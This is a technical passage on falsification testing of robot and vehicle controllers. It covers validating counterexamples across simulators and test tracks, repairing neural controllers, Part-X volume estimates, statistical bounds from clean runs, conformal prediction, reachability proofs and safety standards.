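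A temporal-logic formula might not help much here. For example, the robustness of "the object is at some point more than 5 centimetres above the table" measures how high the robot lifted the object. A robot that nearly dropped the object before lifting it 30 centimetres would score the same as one that lifted it equally high with a firm grip. A useful margin would have to measure the grip, for example through the contact forces in the simulation.

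Kanwal and colleagues describe GR00T-N1.6's success rate as falling from 64.4% in random testing to 34.7% in the search. The robot was the same in both cases, and only the choice of scenes changed. The 35.6% failure rate from random testing estimates how often the robot fails in scenes drawn evenly from the permitted ranges. The 65.3% failure rate from the search measures how well the search works, and is not the rate to expect in use unless the scenes there are equally unfavourable.

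Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLAMotor*, choose tests without running any simulations first. Their tool generates random scenes and compares the model's internal representation of each with those of its training examples. It keeps the scenes furthest from anything in the training data and removes near-duplicates. On four manipulation tasks, 92.3% of the selected tests made the robot fail. The significance of that rate depends on how often the model fails in random scenes, and OpenVLA failed in 95% of Kanwal and colleagues' random scenes. The method also requires the training data and access to the inside of the network, which a company that buys a finished model may not have. Here too, a failure means the robot did not complete its task, so a robot that knocks over a glass on the way to a successful grasp could pass.

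Liao and colleagues then used a vision-language model to plan corrections for the failed runs and trained the robot models on the corrected versions. This raised the success rate by 49% in simulation and by 57.5% on real robots, a more encouraging result than TaxiNet's from extra failure images. One possible reason is that the new examples showed successful movements and covered many kinds of failure, whereas the most harmful TaxiNet images all came from one stretch of runway.

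### Generated scenes and scenarios

In all these studies, a person decided which properties of the scene could vary. Generative models can relax this limit in two different ways.

A language model can write the scenario, for example by turning an accident report into a Scenic program. An ordinary falsifier can then search for values of the program's numeric parameters that make the system violate a temporal-logic requirement. The language model may generate a situation that the engineer would have missed, such as a child running after a ball. It may also misrepresent the report, so someone should check that the program describes the intended accident.

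An image or video model can replace a conventional simulator for rendering the scene. This can produce more realistic images and a wider range of road surfaces, weather and clothing, but the tester no longer knows the true position of every object. The model may add an unrequested pedestrian or omit a requested one, in which case the tested network may be right to report nobody on the road. The formula needs the true distance to each object. If the tester has to estimate that distance with a second network, that network's errors can look like violations or hide real ones.

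As a compromise, the tester can keep the conventional simulator for positions and movements and use the generative model only to make its images more realistic. The tester still has to check that the pedestrian appears in the converted images, but the robustness of a no-collision requirement depends on positions that the simulator has calculated exactly.

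## Checking a counterexample and repairing the system

A counterexample must come from a valid run to prove that the model violates the requirement. The tool may have used a forbidden input or scored the trace incorrectly, or the simulator may have behaved oddly in a way that can't be reproduced. Engineers should rule these out before changing anything, because a repair prompted by a false alarm can make a sound controller worse.

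### Replaying and rescoring the run

The engineer should start by simulating the input again outside the falsification tool. This requires the control points, the interpolation rule, the initial state, the simulator's settings and any random seeds. The next steps are to confirm that the input is allowed, to recompute the score with a different program from the one that guided the search, and to change the input slightly to see whether the violation persists.

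The ARCH-COMP competition has checked its results independently since 2021. Each team submits its input signals with a verdict and, if available, a score. A separate validator checks that the inputs stay within their ranges, that the verdict is correct and that any score agrees with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues stress that they saw no sign of cheating and that the purpose is to catch technical and human errors. The 2026 results contain several disputed cases.

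Rounding led the validator to reject some of ARIsTEO's inputs for requirement AFC27, where the throttle angle in Toyota's fuel controller must stay below 61.2 degrees. The angle was always below the limit in the simulations, but by so little that exporting it to a text file rounded it up to exactly 61.2. The competition limits the precision of these files to keep them small. Saving only the control points would keep the files small without rounding, since ten numbers describe the throttle in this benchmark, while a 51-second signal sampled every hundredth of a second has about 5,100 values.

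FalCAuN's disputed violations came from how it samples signals over time. Suppose a car must exceed 60 mph at some point during a run, and the tool reads the speed every two seconds. If the speed peaks at 61 between readings of 59 and 58, the car meets the requirement, but the readings alone show a violation. FalCAuN now also uses the highest and lowest values between control points, which prevents this error in simple formulas but not in formulas with one time operator inside another. CC4, a requirement on the gap between two cars, has three nested operators, and the validator did not confirm FalCAuN's results on it.

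Other disputes remain unexplained. Part-X reported a violation of AFC27 in all ten runs, and the validator confirmed none of them. Part-X also estimated that 59% to 73% of the permitted inputs violate this requirement, yet random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations. The two results can't both be right for the same problem, so Part-X may well have run a different version of the model, the inputs or the formula. The fault could also be in the validator, which the organisers plan to check for bugs.

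To see whether a violation persists, an engineer could randomly move each control point by up to 1% of its range and repeat this 50 times. The full-throttle run exceeds the 120 mph limit by only 0.2 mph, so easing the pedal slightly may keep the car within the limit. The run would still be a valid counterexample, but a violation that disappears after a 1% change will be hard to reproduce on a real car, where nobody can set the pedal that exactly.

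### When identical runs give different verdicts

The transmission model always returns the same trace for the same input, but many driving simulators do not. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, across repeated tests with the same starting conditions and events. Ebadi and colleagues could not fully reproduce many of the failures they found in Baidu's Apollo software, mainly because Apollo itself is not deterministic.

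Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, meaning their outcome could change between identical runs. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, cite a study by Amini and colleagues in which 4% to 68% of driving tests were flaky by one measure, depending on the setup, and up to 74% by another.

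How to interpret an intermittent failure depends on what makes the runs differ. Valle and colleagues studied three systems: an elevator dispatcher that uses a randomised algorithm to assign lifts, a robot arm whose control model turns random noise into movements, and a small rover that varies mostly because of its simulator and the timing of messages between programs. If the dispatcher or the arm fails in three runs out of ten, the product has a fault that shows up 30% of the time. If the rover fails that often, the cause may be delays that the real machine doesn't have.

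A single replay is therefore weak evidence. An input that fails 30% of the time will pass five replays in a row with a probability of 17%, and ten with a probability of 3%, so engineers should report how many replays failed. They should also expect the average replay to score somewhat better than the original run, because the search picks the lowest score from hundreds of runs, and that score is probably low partly by chance.

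### Trying another simulator

Repeating a run does not reveal an error that the simulator makes every time, but replaying the input in a different simulator can. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, give the example of a lane-keeping network on a 70-metre road with three bends. The car left its lane in two simulators and stayed within it in a third.

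In the evaluation of the search tool MultiSim, a failure counts as valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. When the search used one simulator, 47% of the failures it found were valid. MultiSim runs every candidate in two simulators during the search and favours candidates on which they agree, which raised the share to 70%. Running separate searches in two simulators and merging the results gave 65%, so most of the benefit came from having a second simulator. A failure that occurs in every simulator could still be false if they all leave out the same thing, such as the slope of the road.

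Simulators also differ in their level of detail. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both a fast simulator, which gives the driving software the true positions of other road users, and a detailed one with more realistic physics. The two simulators agreed on 62% of the scenarios for one of the two driving systems and 79% for the other. Most of the agreement was on runs that passed, and only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators.

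In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches in the fast simulator ran about 610 tests each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Six searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each. SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree and uses the fast one only when agreement is likely. Across three scenarios, it found about twice as many confirmed failures as a search of the same length using only the detailed simulator.

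### From the simulator to a test track

The next step is to test on a real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a Lincoln sedan running Apollo at a closed track in California. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they pause. The requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

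Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulations, about 2% of which violated the requirement. They chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on a track, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Smallest distances on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 1.9–2.2 m | 8 | 5 | 1.6–6.2 m |
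| Safe, but near unsafe cases | 3 | 4.1–5.9 m | 10 | 1 | 1.9–14.4 m |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5.5–6.0 m | 5 | 0 | 2.8–9.0 m |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. The simulations were therefore clearly useful for choosing track tests, but much less useful for predicting distances. In one case, the simulated minimum distance was 5.9 metres, but the car came within 1.9 metres on the track. In another, the minimum ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

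Part of this spread came from the test equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate such effects, Fremont and colleagues measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each again five times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which allows for shifts in both position and time, so a one-metre gap at one point or a one-second delay throughout counts as 1. The distance was 5 to 11 between simulated and real paths, and 1 to 4 between the simulated paths themselves. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly.

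Track tests take too much labor to check many counterexamples. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Controller, requirement or simulator?

If the violation remains after these checks, the engineer should look at the trace and judge whether the behaviour is actually bad. In the track experiment, distance was measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. A pedestrian beside the car can therefore violate the requirement at a harmless distance. The run that hit the dummy had a robustness of −0.44, while another run had −0.92 without a collision. Some of the violations are thus partly due to how the requirement defines distance, and measuring from the surface of the car would fix that.

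A violation that occurs in only one simulator suggests a fault in that simulator. If the behaviour is bad and also occurs elsewhere, the controller is the likely cause, and the engineer has to find out which part of it is responsible.

Besides the critical time, diagnosis tools can find the violation episode, the stretch of the trace that makes the formula false. If a car must stay at least 5 metres behind another and the gap falls below that between 12 and 15 seconds into the trace, those three seconds are the episode. The mistake that caused the violation usually comes earlier, such as braking too late.

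Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, finds which part of an input is needed for a failure. It removes pieces of the failing input, keeps each removal that preserves the failure, and stops when no single remaining piece can be removed without losing the failure. In the full-throttle run, closing the throttle at the last three control points does not remove the violation, but closing it at the fourth as well gives the near miss of 119.6 mph. The engineer then knows that only the first 25 seconds of throttle matter.

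Valle and colleagues adapted the method to flaky systems by repeating runs and comparing the failures statistically. Their faster versions accept several removals provisionally and undo them if a later check fails. One of their tests covers a whole day of elevator traffic with thousands of passengers, so the engineer can save a lot of time. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the removed parts had added random variation.

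**Locating the faulty signal or module.** If the violation disappears when the true value replaces a sensor estimate, the estimate caused it, as in the replays of the taxiing system. Recorded data can also help locate the fault. Fremont and colleagues used Apollo's logs to attribute one of the six unsafe track runs to a failure to detect the pedestrian and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. In the other four, Apollo kept switching between yielding and overtaking, which better cameras would not have prevented.

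Finding which block of a Simulink model contains the fault is harder. Software testers compare which lines of code run in failing and passing tests, and a similar comparison works for parts of a model that are only sometimes active. If a downshift rule fires in nine of ten failing runs and two of ten passing ones, it is worth inspecting. But a block that computes torque runs at every step of every simulation, so this comparison can't show whether it is faulty. The engineer has to inspect its output or replace it with a version known to be correct.

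### How likely and how bad?

Engineers rarely have time to fix everything, so they need to rank the violations. A falsifier ignores probability, but one can search for the violation closest to normal conditions. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this for properties of the system such as a vehicle's mass or a sensor's error. An outer search proposes a change δ from the normal values δ₀, and an ordinary falsifier then looks for a violation in the changed system. The aim is to

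minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to the changed system violating the requirement.

For adaptive cruise control, the smallest distance at which the outer search found a violation was 0.11 on a normalised scale for a learned controller and 0.64 for the conventional one. For the water tank, it was 0.30 for the learned controller and 0.06 for the conventional one. Zhang and colleagues argue that small deviations are more likely in practice. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the distance doesn't measure probability. A 10% change in a car's mass happens whenever passengers get in, whereas a 10% error in a good speed sensor may be very rare.

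The measure of severity should also suit the system. The size of a negative score gives a first estimate but can mislead, as the track collision shows. For a crash, the speed at impact is more informative.

### Retuning or retraining the controller

The engineer can often repair a conventional controller by changing a few numbers. If the gearbox leaves fourth gear too soon after a sudden throttle change, the software could wait for more readings past the threshold before it shifts. The gearbox would then downshift more slowly when the driver wants to overtake, which may violate another requirement. So it makes sense to test a proposed setting on all the stored counterexamples and then run a new search.

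A neural network has no such setting. Retraining it requires examples of the right behaviour, and a counterexample shows only the wrong behaviour. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, obtain the right commands by search:

1. Run the system on many random inputs and pick out the runs that violate the requirement.
2. Find the violation episode in each.
3. Search for a patch, a short replacement for the controller's commands. It must begin no later than the episode does and end no later than the episode's end. The search tries to raise the robustness and change the commands as little as possible.
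4. Simulate the run again with the patch, and repeat until the whole run is safe.
5. Add the corrected run to the training data and retrain the network.

Several patches usually work, and some are safer but change more. AutoRepair can pick the one that only just satisfies the requirement, the one closest to the original commands, or a random one. The table shows the share of 1,000 new random inputs on which each controller was safe.

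| Controller | Original | Just safe enough | Smallest change | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

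For every controller, at least one way of choosing patches helped, though the smallest gains could be due to chance. But each of the three ways also made at least one controller worse, and the first cruise controller's failure rate rose from 2.6% of inputs to 24%. Every patched run was safe, so the retraining caused the new failures. Changing a network's weights to correct its behaviour in one situation can also change its behaviour in others. The taxiing system had a similar problem when its developers added images from one difficult stretch of runway.

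Lyu and colleagues suggest trying different strategies and training settings when this happens. An engineer who tries several should choose the best on one set of inputs and measure its gain on another, since picking the best of three results on the same inputs exaggerates the gain. The method is also slow. Repairing one unsafe run took three to eleven minutes on average, and the first fuel controller had 1,713 unsafe runs, so repairing them all takes more than nine days on one machine.

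The repaired controllers did about as well on new inputs as on the ones used for retraining, so they had not just memorised the corrected runs. However, both sets were random samples from the same range, and a falsifier searches for the inputs that such samples miss. Even the best result, 99.6%, leaves one unsafe input in 250, and 1,500 random simulations would almost certainly find at least one.

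### Handing control to a conventional controller

The engineer can also leave the network unchanged and add a conventional controller that takes over in situations the network handles badly. The handover has to happen while the conventional controller can still prevent the violation. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, plus 10 metres if the handover takes half a second, so a monitor that triggers the handover at a gap of 30 metres can't prevent the crash. Lyu and colleagues similarly point out that blocking a single unsafe command as it occurs may not prevent a violation.

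The best evidence for switching comes from the fuel controller that Song and colleagues tested. Their four searches found violations in 20 of 120 trials with the conventional controller, 40 of 120 with one of the learned controllers, and none with the situation-dependent hybrid. With random switching every second, they found violations in 59 trials. But the situation-dependent hybrid can also be less safe than a learned controller alone, as it was in the chemical reactor.

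After any repair, the engineer should replay the old counterexamples, check the other requirements, and run a fresh search from new starting points. The fresh search is needed because the old one may have stopped at the first violation and missed others. When the repair involves retraining a network, keeping some counterexamples out of the training data also helps. If the network handles the counterexamples it trained on but still fails on the ones held out, it has learned those particular cases and the fault remains.

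## What to conclude when no counterexample is found

After a repair, the engineer hopes that a new search will find no violations. If it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how the search chose its inputs. Random sampling supports the clearest conclusion when it finds no violations, though it is often a poor way to find them.

### What clean random runs show

If the falsifying volume, the share of permitted inputs that violate the requirement, is *p*, then *n* independent random runs all satisfy it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

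(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,500 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the share of inputs that violate the requirement is 0.2%, at 95% confidence. If the true share were higher, a tester would see 1,500 clean runs less than 5% of the time. This differs slightly from a 95% probability that the share is below 0.2%, which would also depend on how likely violations seemed before the test.

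To get the bound on the failure probability below one in a million, the tester needs three million runs without a violation. At a minute each, these would take almost six years on one computer. Runs made before a repair don't count toward the total.

A violation can exist even when the bound is small. None of the competition's 15,000 random runs exceeded the 120 mph limit, which gives a bound of 0.02%, but full throttle does exceed it.

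The bound also applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. On the first-gear requirement, AT51, a tester who saw no violation in 1,500 runs on smooth pedal signals could correctly report a bound of 0.2% for those signals. Yet about 5% of stepped signals violate the requirement. Neither figure is the failure rate on the road, because real drivers don't choose pedal positions uniformly at random.

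### Why the bound fails for a guided search

The derivation assumes that every run has the same chance of a violation, whatever happened in earlier runs. A guided search breaks this assumption because it chooses inputs based on earlier scores. If hill climbing reaches a local minimum after 50 simulations and spends the other 1,450 on small variations of one input, those later runs do little more than repeat the same test.

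The bound may not be conservative for a guided search, which can miss violations that random sampling finds. In Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' comparison, CMA-ES found no violation of the requirement AT51 in 64% of its runs, while random sampling found one in every run.

When a guided search finds no violation, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Suppose an engineer thinks a system is as likely to have violations as not, and the search would find one 80% of the time if any exist. If the search finds none, the probability that violations exist falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the search would find an existing violation only 20% of the time, the probability falls to 44%.

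The engineer can estimate the search's chance of missing a fault by planting faults. If the search finds all 20 planted faults, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of about 14%. This bound applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

A simple compromise is to divide the budget between random sampling and guided search. If the first 1,000 simulations are random and none violates the requirement, the bound is 0.3%, regardless of what a guided search finds in the next 500.

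### Part-X

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, argue that the lack of any guarantee after a failed search keeps falsification out of certification. Their algorithm searches for violations and also estimates the falsifying volume. It starts with the whole space as one region and works as follows:

1. Simulate some inputs spread over the region and some chosen by Bayesian optimisation, then fit a Gaussian process to the scores.
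2. Use this model to estimate the lowest and highest plausible scores in the region. If the lowest is positive, label the region satisfying. If the highest is negative, label it violating.
3. Otherwise, cut the region in half along a randomly chosen input and treat each half in the same way.
4. Keep running some simulations in labelled regions, and reopen a region if new scores contradict its label.
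5. Stop when the budget runs out or every region has a label or is too small to cut.

"Plausible" here means within about two standard deviations of the prediction. A point with a predicted score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 is probably safe, since its lowest plausible score is about 1. If the predicted score were 2 with the same standard deviation, the lowest plausible score would be about −1, so the region would stay undecided. Fitting a separate model to each region helps where the score jumps, as it can when the gearbox shifts.

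Part-X then calculates the falsifying volume from the models' predictions. Repeating the whole procedure with different random numbers gives a confidence interval.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 that must recover from a dive without hitting the ground. They ran it 50 times from each starting altitude, with at most 5,000 simulations per run. From 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated a falsifying volume of 0.0687%, close to the 0.0679% estimated from 250,000 random simulations. From 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a violation in four of its 50 runs, while random sampling found none.

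At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a violation, but Part-X's estimate fell only from 3.3 to 3.1 per million. At 2,350 feet, Part-X's interval ran from zero to about 0.05 per million. Pedrielli and colleagues call an interval that contains zero inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether the risk is acceptable or more simulations are needed.

Part-X also has proven bounds on how much of the space it mislabels. The proofs assume that the score is smooth within each of a collection of regions and that the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known. In practice, Part-X estimates those parameters from the same simulations, so the guarantee depends on how well the Gaussian processes fit.

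Their interpretation of the result can also mislead. They describe the falsifying volume as the probability that a falsifying input exists, but these are different quantities. From 2,300 feet, the volume is 0.07%, yet a falsifying input certainly exists.

### Checking Part-X against random sampling

Khandait and colleagues publish Part-X's bounds for the 2026 competition but decline to analyse them in depth. Random sampling provides a check, because the fraction of its simulations that violate the requirement is a direct estimate of the falsifying volume. The table compares the bounds with these estimates for the fixed input format.

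| Requirement | Part-X runs with a violation | Part-X's 95% bounds | Estimate from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, speed limit | 10 of 10 | 0–0.06% | below 0.02% |
| AT2, engine speed | 10 of 10 | 11.6–27.7% | 5.3% |
| AT52, second gear | 10 of 10 | 0–0% | 1.3% |
| AT54, fourth gear | 10 of 10 | 0–7.7% | 2.1% |
| AT6b, speed with a slow engine | 10 of 10 | 3.4–19.7% | 0.2% |
| CC4, gap between cars | 0 of 10 | 0–0% | below 0.02% |
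| CCx, all gaps | 10 of 10 | 0–0% | 0.07% |

Part-X's estimate of zero falsifying volume for AT52 is plainly wrong, because Part-X found a violation in every run, after 66.5 simulations on average. The estimate of 1.3% from random sampling is based on only ten violations, but even allowing for chance, the true share should be between about 0.6% and 2.3%.

An estimate can be zero despite these violations because Part-X calculates it from the models' predictions and does not count the violations it has found. A Gaussian process may predict a negative score only very close to a violating input. With ten input values, a neighbourhood that spans a fifth of each range fills 0.2¹⁰ of the space, or about one ten-millionth. Part-X evaluated each region's model at 10,000 random points, which would almost certainly all miss such a neighbourhood. With the F-16's three input values, a neighbourhood of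 the same width would fill 0.8% of the space, which may be why Part-X did so much better on the F-16.

The confidence interval measures how much the estimates vary between runs, so it doesn't reveal the error. If every run wrongly returns zero, the interval has no width.

Part-X also erred in the other direction, with a lower bound that was clearly too high on ten of the requirements for the transmission and the line of cars. On AT6b, its lower bound was 3.4%, 16 times the random estimate. Its own search supports the lower figure, because it needed 308 simulations on average to find a violation, whereas random inputs would need about 29 if 3.4% of them violated the requirement. One possible reason for the high bounds is that Part-X counts areas where a model is merely uncertain.

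For the steam condenser with free-form inputs, Part-X found no violation and again reported an estimate of zero, although FReaK had found violations of the same requirement in all ten of its runs in 2025. This estimate is harder to judge because the violating signals may lie outside the family of free-form inputs that Part-X searched. Even a correct estimate for one family of inputs would therefore not show that the controller is safe.

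### Estimating rare violations

When violations are rare, importance sampling can estimate their probability with far fewer simulations. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes violations more common, then corrects for the exaggeration. If *f*(*x*) is the realistic probability density of an input and *g*(*x*) the one used for the test, the estimate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over all violating runs

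Suppose a violation needs the throttle within 5% of fully open at four control points, which happens once in 160,000 uniform samples. The tester instead draws half of all throttle values from that top 5%. One run in 16 is now a violation, and each is given a weight of (0.05/0.5)⁴, or 0.0001, to correct for the oversampling. Multiplying 1/16 by this weight gives the original probability of 1/160,000. About 1,600 simulations would produce 100 violations and an error of roughly 10%, while uniform sampling would need 16 million simulations to do the same.

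In this example, the tester already knew where the violations were. A tester who doesn't know this can use the cross-entropy method to look for a suitable distribution by repeatedly fitting it to the lowest-scoring runs. A related technique, multilevel splitting, estimates the chance of getting from each level of danger to the next and multiplies the results.

These methods have no fixed size limit, but importance sampling becomes unstable with many inputs. If the ratio *f*/*g* varies between 0.5 and 1.5 for each of 40 input values, the combined weight can be anything from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁷, and a few runs may dominate the estimate. A greater danger is a second kind of violation that the chosen distribution almost never produces. The estimate will then be too low, and its calculated error will be misleadingly small. If the tester finds no violations, the estimate is zero, and the 3/*n* bound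 does not apply to the realistic distribution.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to any model that predicts the score, such as a surrogate. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a one-sided version. The tester takes runs that were not used to fit the model and records how far the model overestimated each score, counting underestimates as zero. With 99 such runs and a 95% guarantee, the tester takes the 95th smallest of these errors and subtracts it from every new prediction. If that error is 3 mph and the model predicts a margin of 5 mph for a new input, the lower bound on the margin is 2 mph.

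At least 95% of such bounds will be correct on average, however complicated the system and however poor the model. A poor model only makes the bounds too low to be useful. But *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) stresses that this average is also taken over the random choice of calibration runs. The tester has only one set of runs, and the bounds computed from it may be correct less than 95% of the time.

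The same distinction applies to clean random runs. The chance that a new random run will score lower than all of 1,500 earlier ones is at most 1 in 1,501, or 0.07%. This is lower than 3/*n*, which is 0.2% here, because it averages over every set of 1,500 runs the tester might have drawn, while 3/*n* allows for an unusually lucky set.

Conformal prediction requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Runs that a falsifier chose for their low scores don't meet this condition, and neither do runs on a road that differs from those in the calibration data. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested the method under changed conditions, and coverage fell short of the 90% target in nearly all cases. A robust version allows for a limited change in the data, but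 the actual change exceeded the limit in every case, even for data that were supposed to come from the original conditions.

### Proving small neural-network loops safe

Reachability analysis needs no assumption about how likely an input is. For a neural-network controller, a tool begins with a set of starting states. In each control period, it encloses every command the network could give, then uses the plant's equations to enclose every state that could follow. *SoK* (2026), which compares formal and conformal methods, describes them as offering different kinds of assurance, with neither simply a stronger version of the other.

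Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present results from four such tools on 12 problems. On adaptive cruise control, all four proved that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds each. One tool, immrax, modelled the network as updating its command continuously instead of every tenth of a second, so its proof is for a slightly different system. The proofs cover a range of starting positions and speeds but only one braking command, whereas a falsifier can vary the braking throughout the run.

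The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. They are also feedforward, so these results don't extend to the condenser's recurrent network. The tools need the plant's equations, so they can't be used with a black-box simulator.

Larger starting sets and longer runs are harder to verify, because each step adds some states to the enclosure that the system can't reach. On a quadrotor, CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only with ranges of starting positions and speeds that were a hundred times smaller.

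No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem, although its plant equations are linear and its simulations look safe. The difficulty is a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. JuliaReach proved that the requirement holds for half the range of starting speeds.

Training a controller to tolerate uncertainty about the system's state can make a proof easier. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained this way.

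Falsification is useful alongside these tools. CORA begins with random simulations, and if one violates the requirement, it rigorously checks that simulation instead of attempting a proof. All three tools applied to an airplane problem found violations, so nobody needed to try to prove it safe.

### Falsification in a safety argument

Car makers have to support their claims with a safety argument, a structured case that combines test results, proofs, reviews and assumptions. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization are especially relevant:

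- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, including through software faults. It ranks hazards by integrity level, from A to D, and recommends more demanding verification at higher levels.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this work to machine learning in road vehicles, including the training data and the evidence that a trained component is safe enough.

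None of these standards specifies how many falsification runs without a violation would make a system acceptable. Under ISO 26262, falsification can supply tests of stated requirements, which engineers combine with other evidence such as the share of the code's branches that the tests execute. The standard also requires engineers to consider what would happen if a software tool failed to detect an error. A falsifier can be expected to miss some errors, so the argument needs other evidence too.

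Falsification fits ISO 21448 more naturally. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and asks developers to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A counterexample can reveal a hazardous scenario that developers didn't know about. A search that finds no counterexample gives some reason to think that fewer of these scenarios remain, but it doesn't measure their risk. Measuring that risk requires driving in representative conditions. By the same reasoning as before, *T* hours of such driving without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*T* failures per hour. Showing a rate below one failure per ten million hours would therefore take about 30 million failure-free hours.

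For a learned controller, the developers also have to identify in their argument the exact weights they tested and explain how the training, calibration and test conditions relate to real use. If they retrain the controller, they have to repeat the tests or justify relying on the old ones.

### When to stop

The most common stopping rule in published work is a fixed budget, such as 300 simulations in Song and colleagues' experiments or 1,500 in the competition. These budgets make comparisons between tools fairer but aren't based on a safety target. Companies rarely publish their stopping rules.

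A team can calculate in advance how many runs a statistical claim requires. To claim that the violation probability is below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 random runs without a violation, with inputs drawn from an agreed distribution. It should fix this number before starting and count every run, because discarding a violation invalidates the bound.

A sensible rule for guided search is to stop once several searches from different starting points level off at about the same score, and that score is comfortably larger than the model's error. On the F-16 starting at 2,350 feet, the lowest ground clearance found was 11.6 feet with Part-X and 11.7 feet with random sampling. Stopping there would be reasonable if the model's altitude could be wrong by 5 feet. With a possible error of 20 feet, more simulations would not help, and the engineers should improve the model or increase the safety margin.
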